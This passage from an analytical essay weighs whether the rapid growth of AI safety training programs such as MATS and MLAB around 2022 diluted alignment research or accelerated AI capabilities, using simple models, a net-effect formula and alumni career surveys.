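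Soares also suggested that, more realistically, only a tenth of the people on the short pieces would do the job correctly, and only half the time. Those pieces would then need about 720 people, rather than 36, for 25 years. The technical field had about 300 people in 2022, so by his invented numbers it still had room to grow. He nevertheless believed the sequential work was the real bottleneck. If very powerful AI arrived after 24 years, the four long pieces would be unfinished no matter how many people had worked on the short ones.

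Applying Amdahl's law to alignment requires knowing what share of the work is sequential, and nobody has measured that. The law also leaves out the time spent on coordination, so it overestimates how much large teams speed up the work. One of Soares's readers argued that quadrupling a team without good management can bring a project to a halt, and that a researcher with no particular talent for management should expect the first several attempts at stacking to fail. On the other hand, the law describes a single route to the solution, and a newcomer might find a shorter one.

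### Searching for one outstanding idea

If the solution depends on somebody having an exceptionally good idea, more people give the field more chances. The Pareto distribution is a common model for this. It describes quantities such as wealth, where a few cases are much larger than the rest. Suppose each person produces one idea, and the chance that it is worth more than *x* times the minimum is 1 ÷ *x*ᵃ. A low exponent *a* means that the best ideas are far better than ordinary ones. The best of *n* ideas should be roughly as good as the level that one idea in *n* exceeds. Setting 1 ÷ *x*ᵃ equal to 1 ÷ *n* gives *x* = *n*^(1/*a*). If *a* is above 1, the expected value of the best idea grows at about the same rate.

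| Number of people multiplied by | Speed, if half the work is sequential (starting from one person) | Value of best idea, *a* = 1.1 | Value of best idea, *a* = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 66 | 4.6 |

When the exponent *a* is 1.1, the best idea improves almost in proportion to the number of people, but when *a* is 3, a hundred times as many people produce a best idea less than five times as good. One of Soares's readers had simulated a similar search with a heavy-tailed distribution (one with a low exponent) and also found a roughly proportional improvement. The right exponent for alignment is unknown, so the model can support either side.

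The model also leaves out time. An idea 3.5 times as valuable doesn't arrive 3.5 times as soon, and it may still take decades to work out. The model assumes that everyone thinks independently, but newcomers who defer to their mentors add fewer new ideas than the same number of independent thinkers would. Somebody also has to recognize the best idea, which could be hard in a field with so little ground truth, and harder still with a hundred times as many proposals to read.

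### The case for working in parallel

Several of Soares's readers thought it was healthy for researchers to go separate ways. Nobody knew which approach would be quickest, so they favored exploring many and converging on the best ones later. One reader compared the separate agendas to a tunnel dug from both ends, where the teams can't see each other until they meet. Another pointed out that failed approaches also help, because later researchers can read about them and choose a more direct approach.

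Another reader questioned the fixed 30 years. If each researcher's wait is instead random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success every year, the expected wait for the first success among *n* independent researchers is 30 ÷ *n* years. For four researchers that is 7.5 years, the same as if their work had stacked.

This is as extreme as Soares's version, because it allows somebody to succeed in the first week. A compromise is to assume that every approach takes at least 15 years, plus a random wait averaging another 15. One researcher would then expect to succeed after 30 years, while four would expect their first success after 15 + 15 ÷ 4 = 18.75 years, which is 1.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same figure when half the work is sequential, although here the four pursue rival approaches and never help each other. Researchers who don't stack can still save a lot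 of time if their approaches don't all fail for the same reason.

MATS made a similar bet. In its 2023 reply to critics, it said that since the summer of 2022 it had been trying to "parallelize" the field as much as was prudent with the mentors and scholars available. It accepted that rapid growth carried the risks its critics described and that slower, more careful research would be better if there were more time, but its managers already expected very powerful AI fairly soon.

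Kidd argued in more detail that month that existing teams might not have time to finish their work, so the field needed more teams whose approaches would fail in different ways. Kidd wanted these teams to stay small, because an organization that outgrew its research managers would lose focus. Kidd also wanted more research leads, partly because strong newcomers would start new directions, a prospect that worried Soares.

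Short timelines favor parallel work only if at least one useful approach can be finished before powerful AI arrives. If every approach takes 25 years and powerful AI arrives in ten, more teams will not help. One of Soares's readers accepted this and preferred to bet that experiments on current systems would be enough, since otherwise the field would probably fail anyway. That is a sensible way for one person to choose a project, but it gives no reason to believe that the experiments will be enough. If everyone made the same bet and AI took longer than expected, nobody would have started the longer work.

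Hobbhahn's argument that nobody can tell in advance which researchers will matter fits the search model well, because trying many people then makes sense. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow a hundredfold within three to five years, partly so that people could start on agendas that take a long time to produce results. The best researchers could join the same organization later, once their work had identified them. Starting long projects early also partly answers Soares, because they are then more likely to finish in time.

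### Whether newcomers diluted the field

These calculations assume that a newcomer can at worst contribute nothing, but people who worried about dilution thought newcomers could make experts less productive. The commenter who saw no new agendas in 2022 believed that many of the researchers most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers. Top researchers the commenter interviewed often, though not always, complained that their research environment had gotten worse as people with less background joined. A supporter of growth replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of separate organizations, so nobody would have to deal with more colleagues than before. The commenter doubted this, because most newcomers needed guidance and wanted to belong to a single community.

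A lower average is not necessarily a problem, because the best idea can still improve. Suppose a field quadruples in size, and the newcomers' ideas are typically worth half as much as existing researchers' ideas. The average falls by more than a third, but in the search model the best idea becomes about 2.2 times as good at *a* = 1.1 and about 1.1 times as good at *a* = 3. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd similarly expected growth to do more good overall even if it made the average researcher worse. At *a* = 3, though, the small gain could disappear if experts spent even a modest part of their time on newcomers.

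A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure doubted Kidd's expectation that funders and advanced programs could keep their standards high. The commenter argued that people who wanted to belong to the field and felt unfairly shut out would learn to look like good candidates, making every method of judging applicants less reliable. Some might also press the field to lower its standards, as the commenter believed had happened at elite universities. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years without much pressure from rejected applicants, but acknowledged that this could change. MATS's falling acceptance rate doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the rate would also fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons.

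The two also disagreed about whether MATS participants had gotten worse. The commenter thought the typical participant obviously had, and estimated that half of participants could not really explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said the estimate was wrong and that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a programming test had all consistently improved, but did not publish the figures in the discussion. They disagreed partly about what counts as quality. Kidd acknowledged that mentors increasingly wanted people who were good at running experiments and cared less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy, while the commenter cared little about further gains in machine-learning skill.

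Someone who had attended in both 2023 and 2025 guessed that quality had declined slightly. They thought the later cohort had fewer very impressive people, but also fewer very incompetent ones. They had met participants in 2025 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but believed that most were very concerned about it. The first cohorts may also have drawn on a backlog of people who had been interested in AI safety for years. If so, later cohorts would have had fewer such people even if growth had not harmed anyone's thinking.

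### Evidence from outside the training programs

LessWrong tightened its rules in April 2023 after an influx of people who wanted to talk about AI. According to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, comments from new users would stay hidden by default until a moderator approved them. One moderator held posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many, and suggested that people whose posts fell short read for about 16 hours and think for another four before trying again. The influx clearly took up moderators' time, but it came during a surge of public interest in AI, and nothing connects it to the training programs. The new rules support Kidd's view that a forum can defend its standards, though doing so somewhat disadvantages newcomers who want feedback.

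Lightcone Infrastructure opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes, and decided to close it about a year and a half later. One reason a staff member gave in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) was that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in the social environment at the time. This fits the complaint about dilution, but the environment could have been bad for reasons unrelated to newcomers.

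After a large machine-learning conference in Vienna in 2024, the researcher Thomas Kwa reported that many papers mentioned safety or alignment but few were good, because alignment had become a buzzword. He thought many interpretability papers from outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities were no more advanced than those communities had been in 2022. These are one person's impressions, mostly of people the programs did not train. Kwa also saw a lot of progress on debate, so the amount of useful work could grow even as the average paper got worse.

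*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that published many papers a year, new work had trouble getting attention unless it cited papers that were already famous, and the central ideas changed less. This may not support the critics of rapid growth in alignment, because a field of a few hundred people is tiny compared with those fields. Size may also not be the cause. Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's supplementary information that fields may settle on a set of central ideas as they get older, and then grow because those ideas are fruitful.

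The historical evidence is also unclear. One reader recalled great successes by large groups of brilliant people. Another responded with a list of expensive failures, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and argued that people remember the successes better. When LessWrong featured Soares's post, a commenter suggested listing important discoveries and checking how people had made each one, but was not sure how to choose the discoveries fairly.

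Even in 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how quickly fields get better at using many people at once. Trammell was interested mainly in what will happen when AI systems can do research in enormous numbers, and proposed giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents began to duplicate each other's work. Trammell's example was making a small language model more efficient to train, where anyone can measure success. Such a test would be much harder to run on the conceptual work Soares had in mind, because people still disagree about what counts as progress.

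## Whether training machine-learning engineers sped up AI capabilities

A larger alignment field could make faster progress but still fall behind if its training programs also brought very powerful AI closer. Critics of rapid growth saw several ways this could happen.

### How training could help capabilities research

Training machine-learning engineers would speed up AI capabilities most directly if graduates took capabilities jobs, where their training would make them more useful. The harm depends on what they would have done otherwise. If a graduate would have gotten the same job a year later without the program, the program has given capabilities research one extra year of work.

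A program can also attract people who would not otherwise have worked in AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post on field-building by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, recounts how Neel Nanda expected at university to go into finance and later nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Nanda instead did a year of AI safety internships, went to Anthropic, and is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Nanda partly credited Cambridge's effective altruism group and a call with 80,000 Hours. Supporters of field-building can count this as a success because Nanda does safety research. But if similar encouragement led someone from finance to a capabilities team, it could add a whole career to capabilities research rather than a year.

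Other graduates want safety jobs but can't find them. In one online discussion, a participant had heard people at SERI MATS talk or joke about having to work on capabilities if no safety job came up. Suppose a program trains 100 people, employers hire 60 of them for safety work, and a quarter of the other 40 take capabilities jobs. The program produces ten capabilities researchers. If it grows to 140 people and employers still hire only 60, it produces 20. The 40 extra people add ten capabilities researchers and no safety researchers, though the program as a whole still produces three safety researchers for every capabilities researcher.

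Field-building can also spread excitement about AGI to people who never join a program. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, thought in October 2022 that this had been one of the main effects of talking about alignment. In a message that Lightcone later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that people who learned about the risks of AGI did not seem to become more hesitant about racing to build it, and that people worried about AGI had done a very large share of the work toward building it.

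### Why MLAB caused concern

MLAB combined several of these risks, and it taught skills that AI companies hire people for. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021), by Habryka and Buck Shlegeris, offered to teach "modern ML engineering" to people interested in alignment. Participants learned to train a model on several chips at once, first by giving each chip different data and then by splitting the model itself across chips, as companies do when a model is too large for one. They also learned to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On an optional day, they wrote low-level code for Nvidia chips and tried to match the speed of a professional library.

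In Redwood Research's call for the second round, Shlegeris said its curriculum was "not that different" from the best one for machine-learning work at other organizations. About two-thirds of the first group had been students who could not yet take a full-time job, so many of them still had to choose an employer.

MLAB did not require a safety course, but it did consider applicants' motives. The first call was for "technically talented effective altruists", and in the second Redwood said it would strongly favor people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism. That should have reduced the number who went into capabilities research, but people who worry about AI may still know too little about the field to judge which jobs make the danger worse.

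The second call did not mention that graduates might do capabilities research. Redwood Research did not publish the teaching materials in 2022, although several people asked for them and one was considering running an unofficial version in Finland. Redwood later offered the curriculum on request and had no plans for a third round. Restricting the materials would limit spillover into capabilities research, but Redwood didn't give that as its reason.

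In 2026, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker asked Shlegeris about the kind of work the funder supported. Shlegeris thought that getting people to think through the issues around very powerful AI had gone quite well and had probably left the field in a much better position. He was not discussing engineering courses or their effect on capabilities.

Redwood's anonymous critics in 2023 described MLAB as a fairly successful way to recruit, and did not think Redwood's research risked helping capabilities. A supporter of ARENA, a later engineering course with similar aims, believed that MLAB had done even better than ARENA at getting people into alignment work, but imagined that at least a few participants in such programs went on to capabilities research.

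### Kidd's five safeguards

When Ryan Kidd called for more selective programs in a December 2022 comment, the loss of FTX's money was only one reason. Another was that programs used up researchers, engineers and support staff who could have helped other projects. Kidd also thought that a course like MLAB might make participants more employable as capabilities researchers than they would otherwise have been. It might then contribute too little to alignment to make up for the faster progress in capabilities. Kidd suggested five safeguards:

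| Kidd's proposal | How it could reduce spillover |
|---|---|
| Require an introductory safety course before any program like MLAB | Participants understand the danger before they gain the skills |
| Select people who already have machine-learning skills for research programs, rather than teaching engineering | Programs create fewer new engineers |
| Encourage participants to seek money and mentors outside the field, for example in academia | People without a safety job have another way to continue |
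| Interview applicants about their motives | Programs can turn away people who mainly want an AI career |
| Pay about 30% less than technology internships, with slightly less prestige | People who care most about money or status go elsewhere |

Selecting people who already have the skills is probably the most reliable of these, because it does not depend on judging anyone's intentions. But if alignment organizations need engineers and every program requires existing skills, the field has to rely on universities and companies to train them.

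The other safeguards are easier to get around. Applicants can learn what to say in an interview. Lower pay discourages people who want money, but also those who can't afford a pay cut. An introductory course would help if participants took capabilities jobs out of ignorance, but Habryka's observation two months earlier suggests that knowledge alone may not stop them. MLAB had already held its last round by the time Kidd wrote, so the proposals were never tested there.

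### MATS's reply on capabilities

In a May 2023 reply to critics, Kidd described a program that already followed much of this advice. MATS said its typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors generally chose people already involved in AI, so MATS believed most scholars would have worked in AI anyway.

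This is a good answer to the complaint that programs bring new people into AI, at least for machine-learning students. It's weaker for mathematicians and physicists, who have other well-paid career options. It also doesn't address the possibility that MATS made people better at capabilities work they were going to do anyway. MATS had no comparison group to show what its scholars would have done without it.

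MATS also made itself less attractive than jobs in the AI industry. It offered grants significantly smaller than its typical scholar could earn in an industry internship, and it required applicants to know the basics of AI safety and engage seriously with difficult questions about it. But the grants were still substantially higher than comparable academic salaries, so a doctoral student looking for a well-paid summer had less reason to stay away than someone with an offer from a technology company.

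Finally, MATS argued that some spillover would be acceptable. It estimated that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, reasoning that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research had more easy problems left. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, but believed that the other scholars would far outweigh them if it did.

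### A formula for the net effect

MATS's estimate implies a simple formula. Let *S* be the number of extra safety researchers a program causes and *C* the number of extra capabilities researchers. Both are counterfactual effects, so people who would have done the same work anyway don't count. Let *r* be the number of extra capabilities researchers it takes to cancel the benefit of one extra safety researcher. Then:

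net effect = *S* − *C* ÷ *r*

The result is measured in safety researchers. MATS put *r* between 5 and 10. For a hypothetical program that causes 30 extra safety researchers and five extra capabilities researchers:

| *r* | Calculation | Net effect |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10 | 30 − 0.5 | +29.5 |
| 5 | 30 − 1 | +29 |
| 1 | 30 − 5 | +25 |
| 1/6 | 30 − 30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30 − 50 | −20 |

It makes almost no difference whether *r* is 5 or 10. The program does harm only if *r* is below *C* ÷ *S*, which is one-sixth here, meaning one capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than six safety researchers. Even MATS's lowest estimate of *r* could be almost 30 times too high before the program became harmful. But nobody has measured *r*, and people who fear that AI will soon cause a catastrophe can reasonably believe *r* is very low.

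An engineering course needs a higher *r* to do more good than harm if more of its graduates do capabilities research. If such a course added 15 safety researchers and 20 capabilities researchers, *r* would have to be above 1.33. Kidd's safeguards were meant to lower *C*, which would make the result depend less on *r*.

*C* can also be negative. If MATS was right that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, it may have persuaded some who would have done capabilities research to do safety research instead. If, for example, 20 scholars would have gone into capabilities research without MATS but only five did after attending, *C* is −15 and the program does good whatever the value of *r*. This would be a better defense than the one MATS gave, but MATS would have to show that those scholars were headed for capabilities research rather than other AI work.

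### What *r* could be

One argument for a high *r* is that the safety field is much smaller. A reader of the Coefficient Giving post illustrated this with invented figures of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, a split the reader considered very pessimistic, the ratio would still fall from 10:1 to 7:1. If a 1% increase in the safety field did as much good as a 1% increase in the capabilities field did harm, *r* would be 10, and the net effect would equal adding 500 − 50 = 450 safety researchers.

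But those two percentages may not be equally important. In the discussion of *The Safety/Capabilities Ratio*, a critic of this reasoning argued that even with 100 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, 100 capabilities researchers could build something lethal before 10,000 safety researchers found a safe plan. The critic added that if safety researchers conclude only that a system is unsafe to build, companies may build it anyway, in which case a better ratio would not save anyone.

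Another argument for a high *r* is that adding a few people hardly speeds up capabilities research. A participant in a different discussion guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would partly duplicate each other's work and computing power also limits progress. At that rate, five extra people in a field of 10,000 would speed up progress by about 0.015%. If very powerful AI was ten years away, it would arrive about 13 hours sooner. Thirty more safety researchers could plausibly do enough good to make up for that.

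This calculation assumes the five are average, and MATS's comparison likewise uses typical researchers. Both may understate the harm if a few people do most of it. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 people who enter capabilities research each do one unit of harm, and one founds a major AI company and does 10,000. The average harm is then about 11 units, though the typical person does only one. An *r* of 5 based on typical researchers falls to about 0.45, and the net effect in the example above drops from +29 to +19. Safety researchers may also vary greatly, in which case the average benefit would be higher too.

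People who come through safety programs may also be unusually good at capabilities research. Habryka suspected that people who think about AGI all day are substantially better at making progress toward it than the average AI researcher. Another explanation, which Habryka thought somewhat less likely, is that the alignment community might attract intelligent people who are open to strange ideas. MATS's remark about image generation would then be irrelevant, because someone who had spent months thinking about AGI would be less likely to choose work on image generation.

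The value of *r* also depends on how much good safety researchers do. If John Wentworth was right that most of them work on easy problems that do not matter for survival, an extra one does little good, and very little capabilities research would cancel the benefit.

In the discussion of the Coefficient Giving post, a commenter from MATS gave a more optimistic estimate than the program had in 2023. This was probably Kidd, since the commenter called MATS's graduates "our alumni" and seemed to be revising the estimate from the 2023 reply. The commenter now thought "the net-neutral ratio of new median safety to capabilities researchers" was probably closer to 1:100, though 1:10 wasn't crazy. Safety comes first in the ratio, so one safety researcher would make up for 100 capabilities researchers, and *r* would be 100. The commenter then gave the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among alumni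 as 8:1, in the same order. If it instead took 100 safety researchers to make up for one capabilities researcher, *r* would be 0.01, and eight safety researchers and one capabilities researcher would have a net effect of 8 − 100 = −92. The commenter would then have been admitting that MATS did enormous harm. The comment gave no reasons for the new estimate.

### The 2026 dispute over the founding of AI companies

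The most damaging criticism concerns a few founders rather than the hundreds of people who attended courses. In the same discussion, a critic argued that efforts to get people working on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic said that field-building had "probably been strongly net negative to date" if those companies counted, but that it wasn't clear whether they should.

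Habryka had made a similar point in January 2023, writing that the effective altruist and rationalist communities, along with ideas about alignment, had played a substantial role in founding all three. Habryka thought this had probably had a large, though uncertain, effect on how soon AGI would arrive, and would have felt better about a world without any of the three. Little more than a year after helping to announce MLAB, Habryka worried that much of the current field-building work was doing harm.

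In the formula, this adds three extremely harmful entries to *C*. If each company did as much harm as 10,000 ordinary capabilities researchers, then even at *r* = 5 it would take 6,000 extra safety researchers to offset all three, far more than the whole field had in 2025.

The Coefficient Giving grantmaker had heard versions of this argument and did not find them very persuasive. Anyone who blames field-building for the AI companies should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks, and the grantmaker thought the world would be worse off if neither existed. Without field-building, AI might have developed somewhat more slowly, but probably not slowly enough for society to use the extra time well, and people would have understood the risks less.

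The grantmaker also argued that a training program could now speed up AI much less than before, because so many people and so much money had gone into the field for reasons unrelated to safety. For most programs, the grantmaker expected the benefit to safety to be far greater than the contribution to capabilities.

Habryka agreed that critics should count benefits as broadly as costs. The field had publicly worried about AI for a long time, and people now turned to it when deciding what to do. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but still found it "pretty plausible" that field-building had done more harm than good once the companies were included.

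Coefficient Giving is not a neutral judge, because its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and MATS was among its biggest grantees. The argument for counting benefits and costs equally broadly is sound, but it doesn't show which is larger. That depends on when somebody else would have founded similar companies, and on how much people would have worried about AI without the movement. Both are hard to estimate even roughly.

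The criticism is also much weaker against the programs of 2022. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so MLAB and the main MATS cohorts came too late to have led to the founding of any of them. The programs could still have helped these companies grow, or trained someone who will found the next one. The grantmaker's point about the future applies well to ordinary graduates, who are a tiny share of the people entering AI, but less well to an exceptional founder.

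Progress in AI could also make human researchers matter less to both safety and capabilities research. One reader guessed that about half the people who seriously started on AI safety in the next year would never become as good at AI research as the most advanced AI systems. The reader gave this as a reason to put less priority on recruiting beginners, but such people would presumably add little to capabilities research either.

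Habryka thought field-building could do good or harm, and suggested judging a program by where it sends people. In his view, programs do harm if they mostly lead people to places that reward building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, and do good if they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By this test, a program could do harm even if all its graduates took jobs labeled as safety work.

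### Whether a safety job at an AI company counts as safety

Some program participants went on to do safety work at the companies building the most powerful models. Gabriel Wu took part in REMIX, ran Harvard's AI safety student group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. MATS would count this as a gain for safety, but critics of the companies might say it helps advance capabilities.

Suppose that ten of the 30 extra safety researchers in the earlier example work at such companies. The result depends on where they go in the formula:

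| How the ten count | *S* | *C* | Net effect at *r* = 5 | Net effect at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As safety researchers | 30 | 5 | +29 | +20 |
| As safety researchers who each also do half as much for capabilities as a capabilities researcher | 30 | 10 | +28 | +10 |
| As capabilities researchers | 20 | 15 | +17 | −10 |

With MATS's values of *r*, the program does good in every case. If one capabilities researcher cancels out the work of two safety researchers, whether the program does good or harm depends on the classification.

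Training engineers for safety research could partly contribute to capabilities, because safety research can make AI more profitable. Habryka's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models behave as people want. Habryka guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, greatly increased investment, and might have started an arms race between Microsoft and Google. Habryka also worried that it would make unaligned systems look aligned, so that people would take the problem less seriously.

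A reader of the Coefficient Giving post went further and thought that some alignment work belonged with capabilities, because methods that keep current systems under control may let companies release more powerful ones without helping to control AI far more capable than people. The reader no longer believed the most extreme version of this view. By contrast, the participant who estimated the effect of extra capabilities researchers thought that if 10% of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

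Job titles do not always show whether someone works on safety or capabilities. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) listed an alum on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, among those working on capabilities. The list also included work on startups meant to improve AI safety. Kidd has since discussed "the blurred line between safety and capabilities work" on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

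The same problem affects career advice. Remmelt, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who thinks technical safety research at these companies does net harm, complained to 80,000 Hours about the jobs it recommended there. 80,000 Hours removed a software engineering job on a team handling human data, because it now looked more focused on capabilities than when it was first listed. But Remmelt found that 80,000 Hours still recommended jobs for prompt engineers, IT support staff and product engineers, which Remmelt thought helped the companies grow commercially. Counting someone who takes one of these jobs on AI safety advice as an extra safety researcher is hard to justify.

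One person who replied to Remmelt accepted that some of these arguments made safety jobs at AI companies less desirable, but doubted that the jobs were harmful. If they were, the world would be better off if companies spent less on safety, and the person wanted much stronger arguments before believing that. Safety staff inside a company can study its most advanced models, help it learn to handle risks, influence their colleagues, and sometimes criticize the company publicly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing toward catastrophe.

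In October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for a long time he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. His experience is a reason to be cautious when people at AI companies conclude that their own jobs make the world safer, though it does not show that they are wrong.

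The effect of leaving depends partly on who takes over the work. If the company hires an equally capable and concerned replacement, it loses little and the person who left can do something useful elsewhere. If it hires someone less concerned, or nobody, its models may become less safe. Leaving would slow the company down only if it could not easily do without the person, but the safety researchers it most needs may also be the ones who reduce the danger most.

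Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe companies' AI systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every leading company, not just Anthropic, to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A researcher who makes such a move still works on safety and no longer helps a company build more powerful models. But jobs like this are scarce, and a less experienced person who left without one might end up back in the AI industry.

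## What the career records of participants show

Several organizers have tried to find out what participants did after their programs, which is part of judging whether the programs helped. Their figures look good, but most come from people who chose to answer a survey, and each organizer defined working in AI safety differently.

### Where participants ended up

The fullest record of a 2022 group comes from BlueDot Impact, which now runs the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. BlueDot's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, also posted on LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), covers the 342 people who received offers that year. The organizers judged from the applications that 18 of these people (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, they sent out a survey and checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They counted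 123 people doing such work roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

Because the organizers looked up every participant, the result depends less on who answered the survey. They may have missed people who post little online, and they decided for themselves what counted as safety work. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 342 participants may have done little of the course.

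MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from late 2021 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46%, answered in early to mid-2024, according to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. By their own categorization, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS added these together to get 78%. About 85 alumni did not answer, so the figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

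A later survey is harder to use because its reported results are inconsistent. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered, which would be about 28% of the 446 alumni that The Cognitive Revolution gives for the program. The summary of an analysis by MATS gives the share working at AI safety organizations as 50% to more than 80%, but its table gives 83% to 100% of each cohort. The table also lists between half and all of each cohort as working at "frontier labs", the companies building the most advanced AI. In the most recent group of 18 people, it lists everyone as working at a frontier lab and 94% as working at a safety organization. Either the categories overlap heavily or somebody miscoded the answers.

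| Group | Date | People covered | Share in AI safety | Who decided what counted |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | Early 2024 | All 342 people offered places | 36% | Organizers, from online profiles and a survey |
| First four MATS programs | Early to mid-2024 | 72 who answered (46%) | 78%, including independent researchers | Respondents |
| MATS alumni up to 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 who answered | Inconsistent | Respondents |

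There is less information about MLAB and REMIX. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for alignment* reported in May 2022 that several of the 28 people from January's bootcamp were already working full-time on alignment. Redwood hired three participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job elsewhere in effective altruism. This was a good result, since only about nine of the 28 could have started a full-time job immediately, but it was too early to show what the participants who were still students would do.

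In 2023, a staff member at ARC Evals, which later became METR, said that Redwood's programs and former staff and applicants had become the group's biggest source of recruits, including three employees and two people on work trials. The staff member was socially close to Redwood and had found MLAB extremely valuable. These counts of successful hires cover only a few of the roughly one hundred people who attended the two bootcamps and REMIX.

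### How many went into capabilities research

MATS counted one of the 72 respondents to its 2024 survey (1.4%) as working on capabilities. It had first published a figure of 7%, based on five people, but corrected it because two of the five had attended later programs and two others had answered after the data for the survey's statistics were collected. Including the two late respondents would raise the figure to 3 out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS thought this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

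The numbers are so small that a difference of two people changes the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers substantially. Thirty-five respondents worked or interned on alignment or control, so the ratio was 35 to 1 if one respondent worked on capabilities and about 12 to 1 if three did. People who had gone into capabilities research may also have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety program. If one in ten nonrespondents had gone into capabilities research, the share for all alumni would be about 6%.

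A commenter from MATS gave a less favorable figure in 2026, in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*: 8 safety jobs for every capabilities job. The commenter attributed the ratio to MATS's long-term career data but did not give the number of alumni, the date of the data or the definition of a capabilities job. MATS had said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alum worked, so the new figure may include people who did not answer the survey. The ratio also covers only jobs, which leaves out the large group of independent researchers, who would have raised it.

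The definition matters because many alumni work at AI companies. In a comment on the 2024 survey, MATS said that people on these companies' safety teams had generally selected alignment or control, though some had also selected capabilities. The table below starts with 90 alumni, 80 of them in safety jobs (a ratio of 8 to 1). For illustration, 20 of those 80 are assumed to work at companies building frontier models.

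| How to count them | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 20 do safety work | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| Leave the 20 out | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 |
| All 20 do capabilities work | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 |
| All 20 do safety work, and so do half of the capabilities group | 85 | 5 | 17 to 1 |

The last row is possible because people who tick "capabilities" don't always mean what the critics mean by it. For example, one alum on MATS's corrected list described their work as "alignment and pretraining".

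An outside researcher who looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. The researcher made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment. It excludes capabilities work at smaller companies, and some of the people counted may work in policy or operations. But it covers more people than MATS's survey and doesn't depend on alumni choosing to respond.

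### What people credited for their careers

In 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. In response to an open-ended question, they listed the four most important influences on their current career path.

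Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. University groups came first:

| Influence | People who named it (out of 329) |
|---|---:|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 |
| SERI MATS | 6 |
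| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 |

The low numbers for the training programs don't mean they had little effect on attendees, because the programs were small. MLAB, REMIX and MATS had each trained between 30 and 100 people by early 2023, while 80,000 Hours and university groups had reached many more. The reading course had far more participants than any of the three but got only five mentions, perhaps because it was an introduction and people gave more credit to whatever came next.

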